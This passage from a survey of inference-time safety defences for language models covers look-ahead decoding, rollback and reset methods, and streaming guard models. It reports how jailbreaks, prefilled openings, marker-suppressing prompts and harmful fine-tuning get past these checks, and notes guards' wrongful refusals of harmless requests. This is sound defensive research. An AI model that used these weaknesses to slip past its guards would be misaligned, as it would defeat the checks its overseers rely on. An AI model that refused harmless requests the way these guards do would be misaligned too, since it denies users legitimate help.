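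The same λ doesn't give this guarantee when a decoder picks one token at a time. To follow the Gibbs policy, the decoder would have to weight each candidate token by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over all possible completions. Like the exact safety value, that average is usually intractable. Token-level methods replace it with a score for the prefix, and errors in that score change which responses the system produces, so the average cost of the responses can exceed the budget. The researchers therefore describe LARA as a heuristic when it guides single tokens.

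The guarantee is limited even for complete responses. Best-of-N only approximates the Gibbs policy, because it returns the top response instead of sampling in proportion to the weights. In tests with 20 responses from Llama-3.2-3B, the approximation was close enough to meet a budget of −4.00, with a measured average cost of −4.13. No value of λ met a budget of −5.00 with this model. Because the budget applies to the average, it can be met even when a few responses are very harmful. If 95% of responses have a cost of −5 and 5% have a cost of +15, the average is −4.

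Chittepu and colleagues also compared best-of-N with three token-level methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unguided model, though less harmful. The best of the three was CD-Q, which trains a value function to predict the final score from a prefix. ARGS, which scores a prefix as if it were a complete response, did poorly, as expected from the earlier argument about token-level scores. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model, did better than all four.

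The results were less clear with GPT-4o-mini as a second judge. Its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ, even when λ was zero and harm played no part in the selection. The researchers attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of .73, compared with .13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the calibration may also improve the cost models' scores more than it improves safety as other judges would rate it.

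### Looking ahead only at some tokens

A decoder can save computation by looking ahead only where the choice of token seems to matter. AdaDec, a decoding method for computer code, looks ahead only when the model is uncertain about the next token. If this happens at a fraction f of the positions, the cost falls to

T(1 + fkd).

With f = 0.1, the 200-token response takes 2,200 computations instead of 20,200. Speculative look-ahead is also selective, because it compares k candidates only when a draft gets a low score.

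However, uncertainty about the next token is a poor guide to danger. Entropy, a common measure of this uncertainty, is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. In the example with A (.6) and B (.4), the entropy is .97 bits, so a threshold of .5 bits would trigger look-ahead. In the earlier jailbreak example, where "Sure" has a probability of .9, the entropy is only .47 bits, so the decoder would accept "Sure" without looking ahead. The more completely an attack controls the opening, the less likely the decoder is to look ahead. A trigger based on estimated harm avoids this weakness, but it can still miss harm that isn't yet recognisable in the prefix.

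### Harm that the continuations miss

The range of a look-ahead moves forward with the response, so a 20-token look-ahead reaches harm that begins at token 300 once the prefix is about 280 tokens long. Whether that is soon enough depends on the response. An answer about pesticide toxicity can still end harmlessly if the decoder steers away one sentence before the synthesis route. In the earlier ten-step procedure, the warning may come only after most of the steps. The useful warning is also shorter than d, because the scoring model needs some of the harmful text before it can recognise the harm. With a five-token look-ahead, as in the experiments on harmful conversations, there may be almost no warning.

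Longer continuations don't solve the problem if the decoder examines too few of them. Suppose that 5% of the continuations from a prefix are harmful, and the system samples 16 rollouts. The probability that it finds no harmful one is

(1 − .05)¹⁶ ≈ .44,

even if the rollouts run to the end and the classifier never makes a mistake. To reduce the miss rate to 5%, the system would need 59 rollouts. For continuations with a total probability of 1%, it would need 299.

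An imperfect classifier adds both missed detections and false alarms. If it detects only 80% of harmful rollouts, the miss rate with 16 rollouts rises from 44% to 52%. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless rollouts and the system intervenes after even one flag, a prefix with no harmful continuations still triggers an intervention 28% of the time. Requiring two flagged rollouts would reduce these false interventions, but the system would miss more of the rare harmful continuations.

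Rollouts also multiply the amount of computation. With m rollouts per candidate, the formula becomes T(1 + kmd), which is 320,200 token computations for m = 16 and the earlier values of T, k and d. Sampling 16 rollouts of 20 tokens from the prefix once per sentence adds only 3,200 token computations to a ten-sentence response, but it no longer compares candidate tokens.

Missing a 5% risk on a single ordinary request usually has no consequence, because the response ends harmlessly 95% of the time. But an attacker can send the same request repeatedly, and without an effective check, 20 attempts at a prompt with a 5% risk produce at least one harmful response 64% of the time.

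## Experiments with taking tokens back

Look-ahead examines continuations before the model commits to a token. A system with rollback commits first and deletes tokens if they prove harmful, so most of the extra work is spent on responses that need deletions. If one response in ten has to repeat 40 tokens, a 200-token response takes 204 token computations on average, plus the computation for the check that triggers the deletion. The look-ahead decoder in the earlier example needed 20,200 token computations.

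### Rewinding within a search

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) had a language model evaluate and revise its own text without further training. Their method, Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference (RAIN), adds text in short runs of tokens and uses two loops to choose each run.

The inner loop builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows one branch to its end and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The decoder asks twice with the options in swapped order and averages the answers, because a model may favour one label whatever it stands for. The result updates the average score of every run on that branch, and also the scores of similar alternatives. If "To rob a bank" scores −1, the score of "To rob" falls, and so does that of "For robbing". The decoder then adds new continuations to the end of the branch, rewinds to the root and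 starts again. At each fork it takes the run with the highest value of

v + 2p × √N / (1 + n),

where v is the run's average score, p its probability, n the number of times the search has visited it, and N the total number of visits to all the runs at that fork. The second term steers the search towards probable runs that it has rarely tried.

The outer loop permanently adds to the response the run of tokens that the inner loop visited most. RAIN rewinds only trial continuations, so in practice it is a form of look-ahead in which the results of earlier trials direct the later ones. RAIN can't change the opening of a response if harm becomes recognisable only after the outer loop has fixed that opening.

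On the HH-RLHF prompts, RAIN raised the share of harmless responses from LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, from 82% to 97%, as judged by GPT-4, but responses took 4.4 times as long. Sampling 500 complete responses and letting the model choose the best one reached only 88% and took 500 times as much computation.

Smaller models gained much less. For LLaMA-7B, RAIN raised the share from 64% to 69%, and choosing among 500 responses made no difference. Li and colleagues also measured how often each model's verdict on harmfulness was correct according to GPT-4. The 7B model was right 52% of the time, compared with 81% for LLaMA-30B and 98% for LLaMA-2-70B. Because the 7B model's verdicts were little better than guesses, they gave the search little guidance, however often it rewound.

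The same pattern appeared with automatically optimised attack prompts. RAIN reduced their success rate from 94% to 19% on Vicuna-33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna-7B. The prompts weren't optimised against RAIN, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks that are.

Later research has not settled whether RAIN makes newer models safer. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists RAIN among 27 methods that need no training, but does not test it because of its "significantly higher inference time". The slowest method tested took 19.3 seconds on average with Llama-2-7B, compared with 8.6 seconds without a defence.

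### Discarding the whole response

The reset marker of Zhang and colleagues applies to text that the model has already generated. They trained two base models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with 12,260 pairs for general prompts and 1,367 from a safety dataset. They cut each unsafe response at random points until a guard model labelled the remaining opening unsafe. The model then learned to follow that opening with the reset marker and the safe response. They excluded the opening from the training objective so that the model wouldn't learn to write it.

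This first stage had little effect. Llama used the marker on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts. A second stage used preference training to teach the models to reset after an unsafe opening rather than continue it, and to finish a safe answer rather than reset and turn unsafe. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts and Gemma on 60.6%.

Zhang and colleagues compared these models with versions trained on the same data but without resets. On 1,033 harmful prompts with greedy decoding, Llama gave harmful responses to 1.5% with resets and 5.2% without, and Gemma to 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. On a general conversation test, Llama scored slightly higher with resets (7.12 against 6.68) and Gemma slightly lower (4.96 against 5.20).

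Resets helped more when the model sampled its tokens. With one sampled response per prompt, 2.8% of Llama's responses were harmful with resets and 14.4% without. Over ten attempts at each prompt, Llama with resets still gave at least one harmful response to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% without.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset on half the harmful prompts, although the version without resets gave harmful answers to only 5% of them. In one example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again in different words. Such resets waste time but otherwise do the user little harm. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

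On the harmful prompts, the discarded tokens delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced the number of useful tokens per second by about 12%. Lowering the marker's score slightly during decoding removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. Lowering it a lot doubled the share of harmful responses.

The one-second figure covers only the time spent on discarded text, and a streaming service would face a longer delay. A reset could discard the current text at any time before the response is complete. The service would have to hold everything back until then, or forbid resets after a certain point and give up on correcting harm that appears later.

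Zhang and colleagues also tested four attacks. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sets the opening of the response | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Optimised text that also suppresses the marker | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Long prompts rewritten by a model | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

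The first row is the best evidence for letting a model take text back. SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens, gave almost no protection when the attacker had set the opening. A reset can still work then because it discards the opening.

In the last row, the model failed to reset in only 15.5% of cases, but the attack succeeded in 37%. At least 21.5 percentage points of that success must therefore have come from responses that were harmful even after a reset. Zhang and colleagues observed that responses after a reset were almost always safe, but this evidently didn't hold under the rewritten prompts. A reset discards the response but leaves the attacker's prompt in place, so the model responds to the same prompt again.

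### Deleting only the harmful part

If a model writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment, a full reset discards the code along with the comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a marker that names the type of violation, repeats the offending passage word for word, writes a second marker and then a replacement, and continues from there. Each type of violation has its own marker, so a developer can make one kind of correction more or less likely, for example to relax the rule on medical information for a medical researcher.

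The training data included 128,000 pairs of questions and answers written by Gemma-2-27B. The answers start normally and then include harmful sentences, each followed by a correction. The data also included general instructions and mathematics problems to preserve the model's other abilities.

They tested BSAFE on 100 examples in which the attacker had already written the start of the response, including the first part of an offensive passage. A separate model judged what followed. With Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, the attack succeeded in 52% of cases without BSAFE and in 9% with it. A version of resetting proposed by Qi and colleagues left the rate at 45%. The comparison favours BSAFE because the test examples had the same form as its training data. On 300 requests from HEx-PHI, an existing set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 61% to 5.7%, again with part of the response written by the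 attacker. The only other kind of attack they tested was harmful fine-tuning.

Scores on two sets of mathematics problems hardly changed, and Sel and colleagues concluded that the method does not degrade utility. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, also reports results on general chat questions. When a stronger model compared answers, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the comparisons, while the ordinary version won 71.8%. The mathematics scores did not reveal this loss, which is a reason for caution about claims of preserved utility based only on such scores.

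The newer method, RLBF, changes both the data and the deletion command. The researchers took good answers the model had written and inserted harmful passages at random points where they fitted the context, so they knew exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. With 300,000 such examples, the model won 49.4% of comparisons with the ordinary model, which means answer quality was almost the same. To delete a passage, the model writes a marker for the type of violation and another for the number of preceding tokens to remove. It doesn't have to repeat the passage, which saves about 73 tokens per correction, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

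A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates complete responses and receives a reward for each. Another language model, the critic, determines the reward:

| What the model wrote | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe response, no deletion | +1 |
| Harmful response, no deletion | −1 |
| Harmful passage, deleted and followed by a good continuation | +1 |
| Harmful passage, deleted and followed by a poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
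| Harmless passage, deleted unnecessarily | −0.5 |

The paper argues that these rewards encourage the model to write safe text from the start. They do so only weakly, because a model that writes harmful text and then successfully deletes it earns as much as one whose response was safe throughout. This is acceptable only if the service removes the harmful text before the user sees it.

The researchers tested 2024 Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with between one and nine billion parameters. On harmful requests from a collection of chatbot conversations, the ordinary models gave harmful responses 24–28% of the time and the RLBF models 1–2%. Reinforcement learning without the rewards for deletion lowered the rate only to 22–25%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. When harmful text was inserted after a harmless beginning, RLBF reduced the rate from 68–81% to 3–7%. The first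 training stage alone did about as well on that test (3–6%), but models with only that training still gave harmful responses to 14–17% of the harmful requests without inserted text.

One experiment measured how much the ability to delete contributes by blocking the deletion markers in a model whose rate of harmful responses had fallen from 24% to 1%. The rate rose to 18%. When the researchers blocked the markers only in the middle of the response, it rose to 7%. Corrections in the middle therefore mattered, though corrections elsewhere apparently prevented more harm.

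Scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests stayed within about half a point of the ordinary models'. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model. An attack that optimised the prompt to suppress the deletion markers did no better than one that ignored them, with success rates of 4.7% and 4.3% on two sets of requests.

Like the reset marker, RLBF leaves the deleted text in the model's context. Both methods therefore change what the service releases without undoing the original token selection.

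### A guard model and a buffer

In CARE, a decoding system by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), a separate guard model decides when to go back. The newest 40 tokens always stay in a buffer that the user can't see. Every 20 tokens, the guard model reads the whole response so far, including the buffer. If it finds the text unsafe, the system deletes the 40 buffered tokens, returns the language model's cache to its earlier state and generates 40 new tokens. It makes up to five such attempts.

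With a 40-token buffer at 50 tokens a second, the user waits 0.8 seconds for the first word. The text then arrives at normal speed, 40 tokens behind the model. Each rollback adds another pause of at least 0.8 seconds while the buffer refills. These figures exclude the guard model's running time, and a 300-token response requires about 15 guard calls even without rollbacks.

Rollback can remove only tokens that are still in the buffer. Suppose a harmful passage begins at token 20. When the guard runs at token 40, the passage is 21 tokens long and still entirely in the buffer. If the guard first detects the harm at token 60, the buffer holds only tokens 21 to 60, so the user has already received the start of the passage. With this schedule, the system is certain to catch the whole passage only if the guard can detect the harm within about 20 tokens. A larger buffer allows more time for detection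 but makes the user wait longer.

Hu and colleagues tested several ways of refilling the buffer on the BeaverTails prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model. One was contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that a deliberately unsafe model favours. Another was ARGS, the reward-guided method of Khanov and colleagues. In introspection, the system shows the model the rejected response and tells it to criticise itself, starting with an apology. This self-criticism fills the buffer and becomes part of the response, so the user sees the answer break off, followed by an apology.

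| Method of refilling the buffer | Harmful responses | Quality score | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| ARGS | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Introspection | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

The quality score is the share of comparisons won against a response from GPT-4o, which also acted as the judge. The average wait includes the first 40 tokens and 40 more for each rollback. At 50 tokens a second, a wait of 57 tokens would last 1.1 seconds.

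The strongest result shows that a defence that would ruin ordinary answers can be acceptable if it runs only where the guard has found a problem. When Hu and colleagues applied contrastive decoding at full strength to every token, 6.6% of responses were harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero. When they applied it only after a rollback, responses were safer and the quality score was 49.6.

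Rollback by itself achieved little. In the researchers' pilot experiment, about 12.3% of responses were harmful without a defence, and deleting 40 tokens and sampling again, up to five times, reduced this only to 10.1%. The earlier example with openings A and B suggests why. Suppose the model has written A and then C, which completes a harmful pair. If the system deletes only C, the model still continues from A, so each new attempt has a .7 probability of producing C again, and the probability that all five attempts fail is .7⁵, or about .17. If the system also deletes A, each attempt has a .46 probability of being harmful, and the probability that all five fail is about .02.

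This also fits what Hu and colleagues found when they compared larger buffers with more attempts. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts reduced the share of harmful responses to about 4.5% but no further. With larger buffers and a single attempt, the share fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The largest buffer they tried held 60 tokens, so an average wait of 120 means about one rollback per response. Far fewer than all responses would have been harmful without the defence, so the guard probably interrupted many harmless ones, although some responses may have needed several rollbacks. Quality declined as the wait grew.

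A version that uses less compute rolls back once, applies the defence to the rest of the response and stops calling the guard. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it left 3.5% of responses harmful, compared with 4.6% for the full version. The average wait stayed at 40 tokens, but the quality score fell from 49.6 to 45.4. At most of the weaker settings, it was slightly less safe than the full version.

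### Filling in text out of order

All these methods work with models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models don't have to, so they can be used to test whether that order causes the problem. The common masked type starts with every position in the response blank. At each step, the model predicts tokens for all the blank positions, and the decoder keeps some of the predictions, usually the most probable ones. The other positions stay blank until a later step. The decoder can therefore choose a word near the end before one near the beginning, and each prediction can use the text on both sides.

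Many of these decoders never change a position once they have filled it, so they also commit to tokens, but in a different order. In the two-token example, the responses AC, AD, BC and BD have probabilities .42, .18, .04 and .36. A decoder that fills the second position first would pick C with probability .46 and D with probability .54. D is safe after either A or B, but C leads to a dead end because AC and BC are both harmful. A greedy safety check that evaluates only C would not detect this. Left-to-right decoding has no dead ends in this example, because D can follow either first token.

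So a different order can remove one risk and create another, because in any order the decoder can fix some tokens before it knows the rest. The example shows that this problem is possible in a diffusion model, but not how often it occurs.

A diffusion decoder can also take tokens back by remasking, which turns a filled position into a blank again. After filling in A and C, for example, it could blank out C and predict that position again, or blank out both. Remasking can remove a passage from the middle and keep the text after it. This is harder for a left-to-right model, because the cache entries of all later tokens depend on the deleted passage and must be recomputed.

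Remasking has the same weakness as rollback when a service streams text, because the service can't safely show the user a token that the decoder may still remask. If the decoder can revise any position until the last step, the user has to wait for the complete response. Remasking also needs a way to select the right positions. If the decoder remasks the tokens with the lowest probability, it may keep the harmful ones, since a model under attack can assign harmful text a high probability.

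### Recognising the harm first

Rollback starts only after something detects the harm. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a classifier that runs at every token. They expect backtracking to be harder to apply to errors less obvious than harmful text, such as false statements or faulty reasoning. Even with harmful text, the model sometimes fails to reset. In one of their examples, it writes a message threatening an actor's career and never produces the reset marker.

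If a system recognises 80% of harmful responses while it can still delete the harmful part, and 90% of the corrected responses are safe, it makes .8 × .9 = 72% of the harmful responses safe and leaves 28% harmful. Even if every correction succeeded, 20% would remain harmful. More attempts at correction can't reduce that 20%, because the system doesn't try to correct responses it fails to recognise in time.

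In the reset and deletion methods, the model that generates the text also has to flag it, so a prompt that gets the model to write harmful text may also stop it from using the marker. On Gemma, the rewritten attack prompts in the study by Zhang and colleagues triggered a reset in only 23.5% of cases and succeeded 60% of the time. A separate guard model doesn't share the generating model's weights, and the service can replace it without retraining the generating model. But a guard model can miss disguised harm, and the main experiments with CARE didn't include jailbreaks.

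Fine-tuning can also erase a model's ability to correct itself. Sel and colleagues fine-tuned their Gemma-2-9B model on 100 harmful examples, as a malicious customer might. When they protected only the first few tokens from change, attacks that set the start of the response succeeded 80.3% of the time on HEx-PHI. The rate was 7.7% when they instead protected the positions where the original model was likely to write a correction marker. A company that lets customers fine-tune such a model would therefore have to control how they do it.

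Harm is hardest to detect in time when it builds up gradually. In the earlier ten-step procedure, the text as a whole first appears harmful at the eighth step. If each step takes 30 tokens, a 40-token buffer holds the eighth step and part of the seventh, and the user already has the first six. To withhold the whole procedure, the service would need either a 240-token buffer, which means a wait of 4.8 seconds at 50 tokens a second, or a guard that detects by the second step that the procedure will become harmful.

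## Tests on recorded responses of how early harm can be recognised

Stopping a response, deleting part of it and holding it in a buffer all depend on how soon a guard model recognises harm. Researchers usually measure this on recorded responses, which a model has already finished. They give the guard the user's request and the first token of the response, then the first two tokens, and so on, and note where the guard first flags the text. Because the guard can't change the recording, researchers can compare several guards on the same text. But researchers can't learn from recordings what would have followed an intervention, such as whether the model would have written something safer after a rollback, or how an attacker would have adapted to the guard.

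### On time, late or missed

To score the timing, someone has to mark where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues call this point the onset and define it as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response restates the question, adds a warning and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is the start of the procedure.

Kavumba and colleagues count a detection as on time if the first flag comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, as late if it comes after that, and as missed if there is no flag. They use the end of the sentence because their test data mark the onset only by sentence, and an unsafe sentence usually opens with neutral words. If the first unsafe sentence runs from token 31 to token 50, a flag at token 45 is on time and a flag at token 70 is late. A flag at token 2 also counts as on time, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.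 So does a flag at token 50, but with immediate streaming the user would already have the whole sentence.

Any flag on a safe response counts as a false positive, whichever prefix triggers it. In a live service, a single flag could end the response, even if the guard would have rated the next 200 prefixes safe. The risk of a false positive therefore grows with the number of checks. If a guard wrongly flagged each prefix with an independent probability of 0.1%, it would flag 26% of safe 300-token responses when checking after every token, but 1.5% when checking only at the ends of fifteen sentences. The true difference is smaller because neighbouring prefixes are almost the same text, so real errors aren't independent.

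Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard designed for complete responses, on StreamSafe, a dataset they built for streaming. Its F1 score on complete responses was 95.3%. When they ran it on the text so far after each sentence, it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses at least once. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 91.8% and 59.4%. A good score on finished text is therefore weak evidence that a guard can safely interrupt unfinished text.

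Some guards reduce these false positives by waiting for confirmation. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming classifier from the Qwen3Guard report, flags a response only after two unsafe predictions in a row. This rule removes isolated errors but prevents the guard from acting on a single token. Lenin and colleagues keep the two-token rule for scores of at least .70 but flag a response after a single token if it scores at least .975.

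### Already unsafe, or likely to become unsafe

A streaming guard needs a training label for each prefix, but most datasets label only complete responses. One of the two main ways researchers have derived the missing labels is boundary detection, which looks for the earliest token at which the response has become unsafe. Prefixes that end before that token are labelled "safe", and the rest are labelled "unsafe" or "controversial". Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained on labels of this kind.

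In forecasting, the label for a prefix is the average harmfulness of its likely continuations. This average equals one minus the safety value if a judge scores each complete response as 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful) and the continuations come from the model that the guard protects. In the example with openings A and B, a boundary detector should rate both safe, because the harmful pair is complete only at C. A forecasting guard should score A .70 and B .10, so it could raise an alarm at A.

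StreamGuard, the guard of Kavumba and colleagues, learns to forecast from rollouts. For each prefix they label, the researchers sample 16 continuations, four each from two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. A guard for complete responses scores all 16, and the average becomes the label. Single labels are rough because 16 rollouts often miss a rare bad ending, but training on many similar prefixes should average out much of the error. In use, StreamGuard scores the prefix without generating rollouts. The guards that the researchers timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, always less than the language models in the comparison took to generate their next token.

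How the researchers combine the 16 scores affects the result. When they used the highest score instead of the average, on-time detection rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false positives rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced on-time detection to 82.5% and false positives to 4.1%. The highest score is a harsh label because a single harmful rollout raises it to 1. Opening B, with its risk of .10, would get a score of 1 in 81% of cases.

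The choice of model for the rollouts mattered about as much. On-time detection was 93.8% with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone and 85.9% with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. A likely reason is that some models return to harmless text more often, which makes the same prefix look safer. StreamGuard's forecast therefore describes a mixture of four models, which may behave quite differently from the model it protects in a real service.

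In practice, the labels for boundary detection and forecasting are more alike than their definitions suggest, because both can come from rollouts. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream also sampled continuations from every prefix, looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and then used a language model to confirm the boundary. Boundary detection reduces the rollouts to one point in the response, while forecasting keeps a separate estimate for each labelled prefix. Constitutional Classifiers, a system built for deployment, use a simpler scheme that gives every prefix the label of its finished response. Over many examples, those labels would also average .70 for opening A, but each is as noisy as a single rollout, and the average depends on how many harmful responses the developers put into the training data.

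### Comparing the two targets

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful responses from the Qwen team's test set. The false positives come from a separate set, XSTest-Resp, whose safe responses share much of their wording with unsafe requests. The table gives Qwen3Guard-Stream's results in strict mode.

| Guard | Parameters | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
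|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard | 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard | 3 billion | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

At the largest size, StreamGuard detected about 22 more harmful responses on time and missed about 24 fewer. Each guard wrongly flagged about 17 of 368 safe responses. At the middle size, StreamGuard also had an advantage, but it produced more false positives.

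The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard did better than Qwen3Guard-Stream because it detected more harmful responses, not because it detected them sooner, at least by this test's measure. Of the harmful responses each model detected, StreamGuard detected 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. The results in the table therefore don't show that forecasting gives an earlier warning.

Besides the training target, the guards also differ in their base models and training data. The StreamGuard models in the table started from Llama 3, and Qwen3Guard-Stream started from Qwen3. Kavumba and colleagues removed the difference in base model family by training a StreamGuard on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. It detected 92.3% on time and missed 4.7%, with 7.2% false positives, so the gap to Qwen3Guard-Stream remained. The difference in training data could still explain this gap.

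Both guards lose some accuracy by classifying responses early. On six sets of labelled responses, the average F1 score was 81.9% for StreamGuard and 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, both with 8 billion parameters. A Qwen3Guard model of the same size that classifies the complete response scored 83.6%.

### How much of the response a guard needs

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured earliness as the share of the response that the guard had read when it raised the alarm. To train their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and responses with a label for every word. A language model first decided which sentences were harmful. In those sentences, the researchers labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful and words such as prepositions harmless. A word's label therefore depends more on its sentence than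 on the word itself. In a harmful sentence about mixing chemicals, for example, "bowl" would count as harmful and "with" would not.

The monitor stops a response after it has flagged k tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k increased from 1 to 10, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses that it stopped fell from 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues chose k on separate validation data.

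An ordinary guard with seven billion parameters, trained only on complete responses, wrongly stopped 37% of safe responses when run on unfinished text. The monitor of the same size wrongly stopped 2.3% of safe responses and caught 97% of harmful ones. Its macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for safe and harmful responses, was 97.5%. The best guard for complete responses in the study scored 98.2%, so the monitor lost little accuracy by working on partial text.

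On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens, and it stopped over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or four sentences. How quickly the monitor reacted depends on where the harm began. If it began with the first word, a user whose service streams text immediately would already have seen about 75 words of it, but if it began at word 70, the monitor reacted almost at once. The researchers found that harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the responses, but this doesn't show where the first one usually falls.

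The monitor's high scores may also depend on its test data, which came from the same dataset as its training data. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on three other sets of responses in *NExT-Guard*, and its average F1 score was 74.5%. Part of that drop comes from one set on which every existing guard in their comparison did poorly, so its labels may define harm differently.

SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, checks the text only at the end of each sentence. Yu and colleagues trained it first on complete responses, then on a mixture of complete responses and prefixes, many of them cut close to the first unsafe sentence. Training on the prefixes raised the share of harmful responses that SentGuard flagged within two sentences from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest, a public set of labelled responses.

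Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe responses at some point in the response. The false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. By the same measures, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 70% of harmful responses flagged within two sentences and 9.3% false positives.

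Yu and colleagues count those two sentences from the start of the response, not from the onset of harm. If harm began in the tenth sentence, SentGuard could succeed on this measure only by flagging the response at least eight sentences early. So with a result of 90.5%, either most of these responses were harmful almost immediately, or SentGuard flagged many of them before they contained any harm.

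StreamSafe should be a harder test, because the researchers designed it to include harm that emerges gradually, both in the answer and in the reasoning that some models write before it. SentGuard, which was trained on other examples from the same dataset, flagged 55% of the harmful responses within one sentence, 90% within two and nearly all within six. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was not trained on the dataset, flagged 37% within two sentences and 91% within six. Even in StreamSafe, most gradual harm seems to appear within the first few sentences.

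Checking by sentence also saves time. SentGuard takes about 36 milliseconds per check, and the sentences in the test averaged ten tokens. At speeds up to 160 tokens a second, the model takes longer to write the next sentence than SentGuard takes to check the last one, so the checks can run while the model writes. In the researchers' simulation, this adds 36 milliseconds to a sixteen-sentence response, compared with 576 if the model paused for each check. The user must still wait for the first sentence to be complete.

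### When an early flag is a mistake

Fang and colleagues count early flags as errors. They asked people to mark the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses and compared these positions with the points where three guards flagged the text. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, which were both trained on token labels, flagged text near the start of the response more often than harm began there. The researchers conclude that training on token labels makes a guard react to isolated keywords.

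Their own guard, NExT-Guard, doesn't use token labels. It passes the hidden states of a guard for complete responses through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state by the few features active in it, out of a large number. The researchers choose the features, typically 32, that best distinguish unsafe examples from safe ones. Each new token's score is a weighted sum of these features' activity. The positions NExT-Guard flagged were distributed much like those that people had marked.

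Matching distributions are weaker evidence of good timing than they may appear, because the guard can still be early on one response and late on another. Fang and colleagues also chose responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, which probably excludes harm that builds up gradually.

More importantly, a flag before the onset could be a correct forecast, and Kavumba and colleagues would count it as on time. In the example, a guard that stops every response after A and one that stops every response after B both act before any harm exists, but the first is right 70% of the time and the second only 10%. On a set that contains only harmful responses, the two guards would score the same, whether early flags are rewarded or penalised. To distinguish them, a test must also include safe responses that begin the same way, or rollouts from the flagged prefix.

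*FreoStream* describes a guard that makes a comparable check during generation. An ordinary streaming guard scores each token. When it flags one, a second model built on the same guard predicts a summary of what is likely to follow and reasons about the text as a whole. The system blocks the response only if the second model also classifies it as unsafe. In the paper's example, the streaming guard flags the word "overdose", although the text is about preventing one.

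The researchers tested this on GPT-4o's responses to harmless but sensitive requests. Their starting guard, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, led to wrongful refusals in 28.4% of cases, and the complete system reduced this to 7.2%. Without the predictive step, the rate was 28.7%, so this step accounts for essentially all of the improvement. With DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, the complete system reduced wrongful refusals from 19.4% to 9.4%.

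The predictive step did not help catch more harm. With GPT-4o, jailbreak attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against the complete system and 12.0% without the predictive step. The system makes a prediction only after the streaming guard flags something, and blocks only when both models agree, so it can't catch harm that the streaming guard misses. Attacks succeeded 17.2% of the time against the original guard, and the drop from that rate came from separate changes to the guard's training.

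The prediction also takes time. The second model may write up to 1,024 tokens before giving its verdict, while the protected model continues its response. Overall running time hardly increased, but a service that releases text immediately could send the user much of the response between the flag and the verdict.

### Judging the request instead of the response

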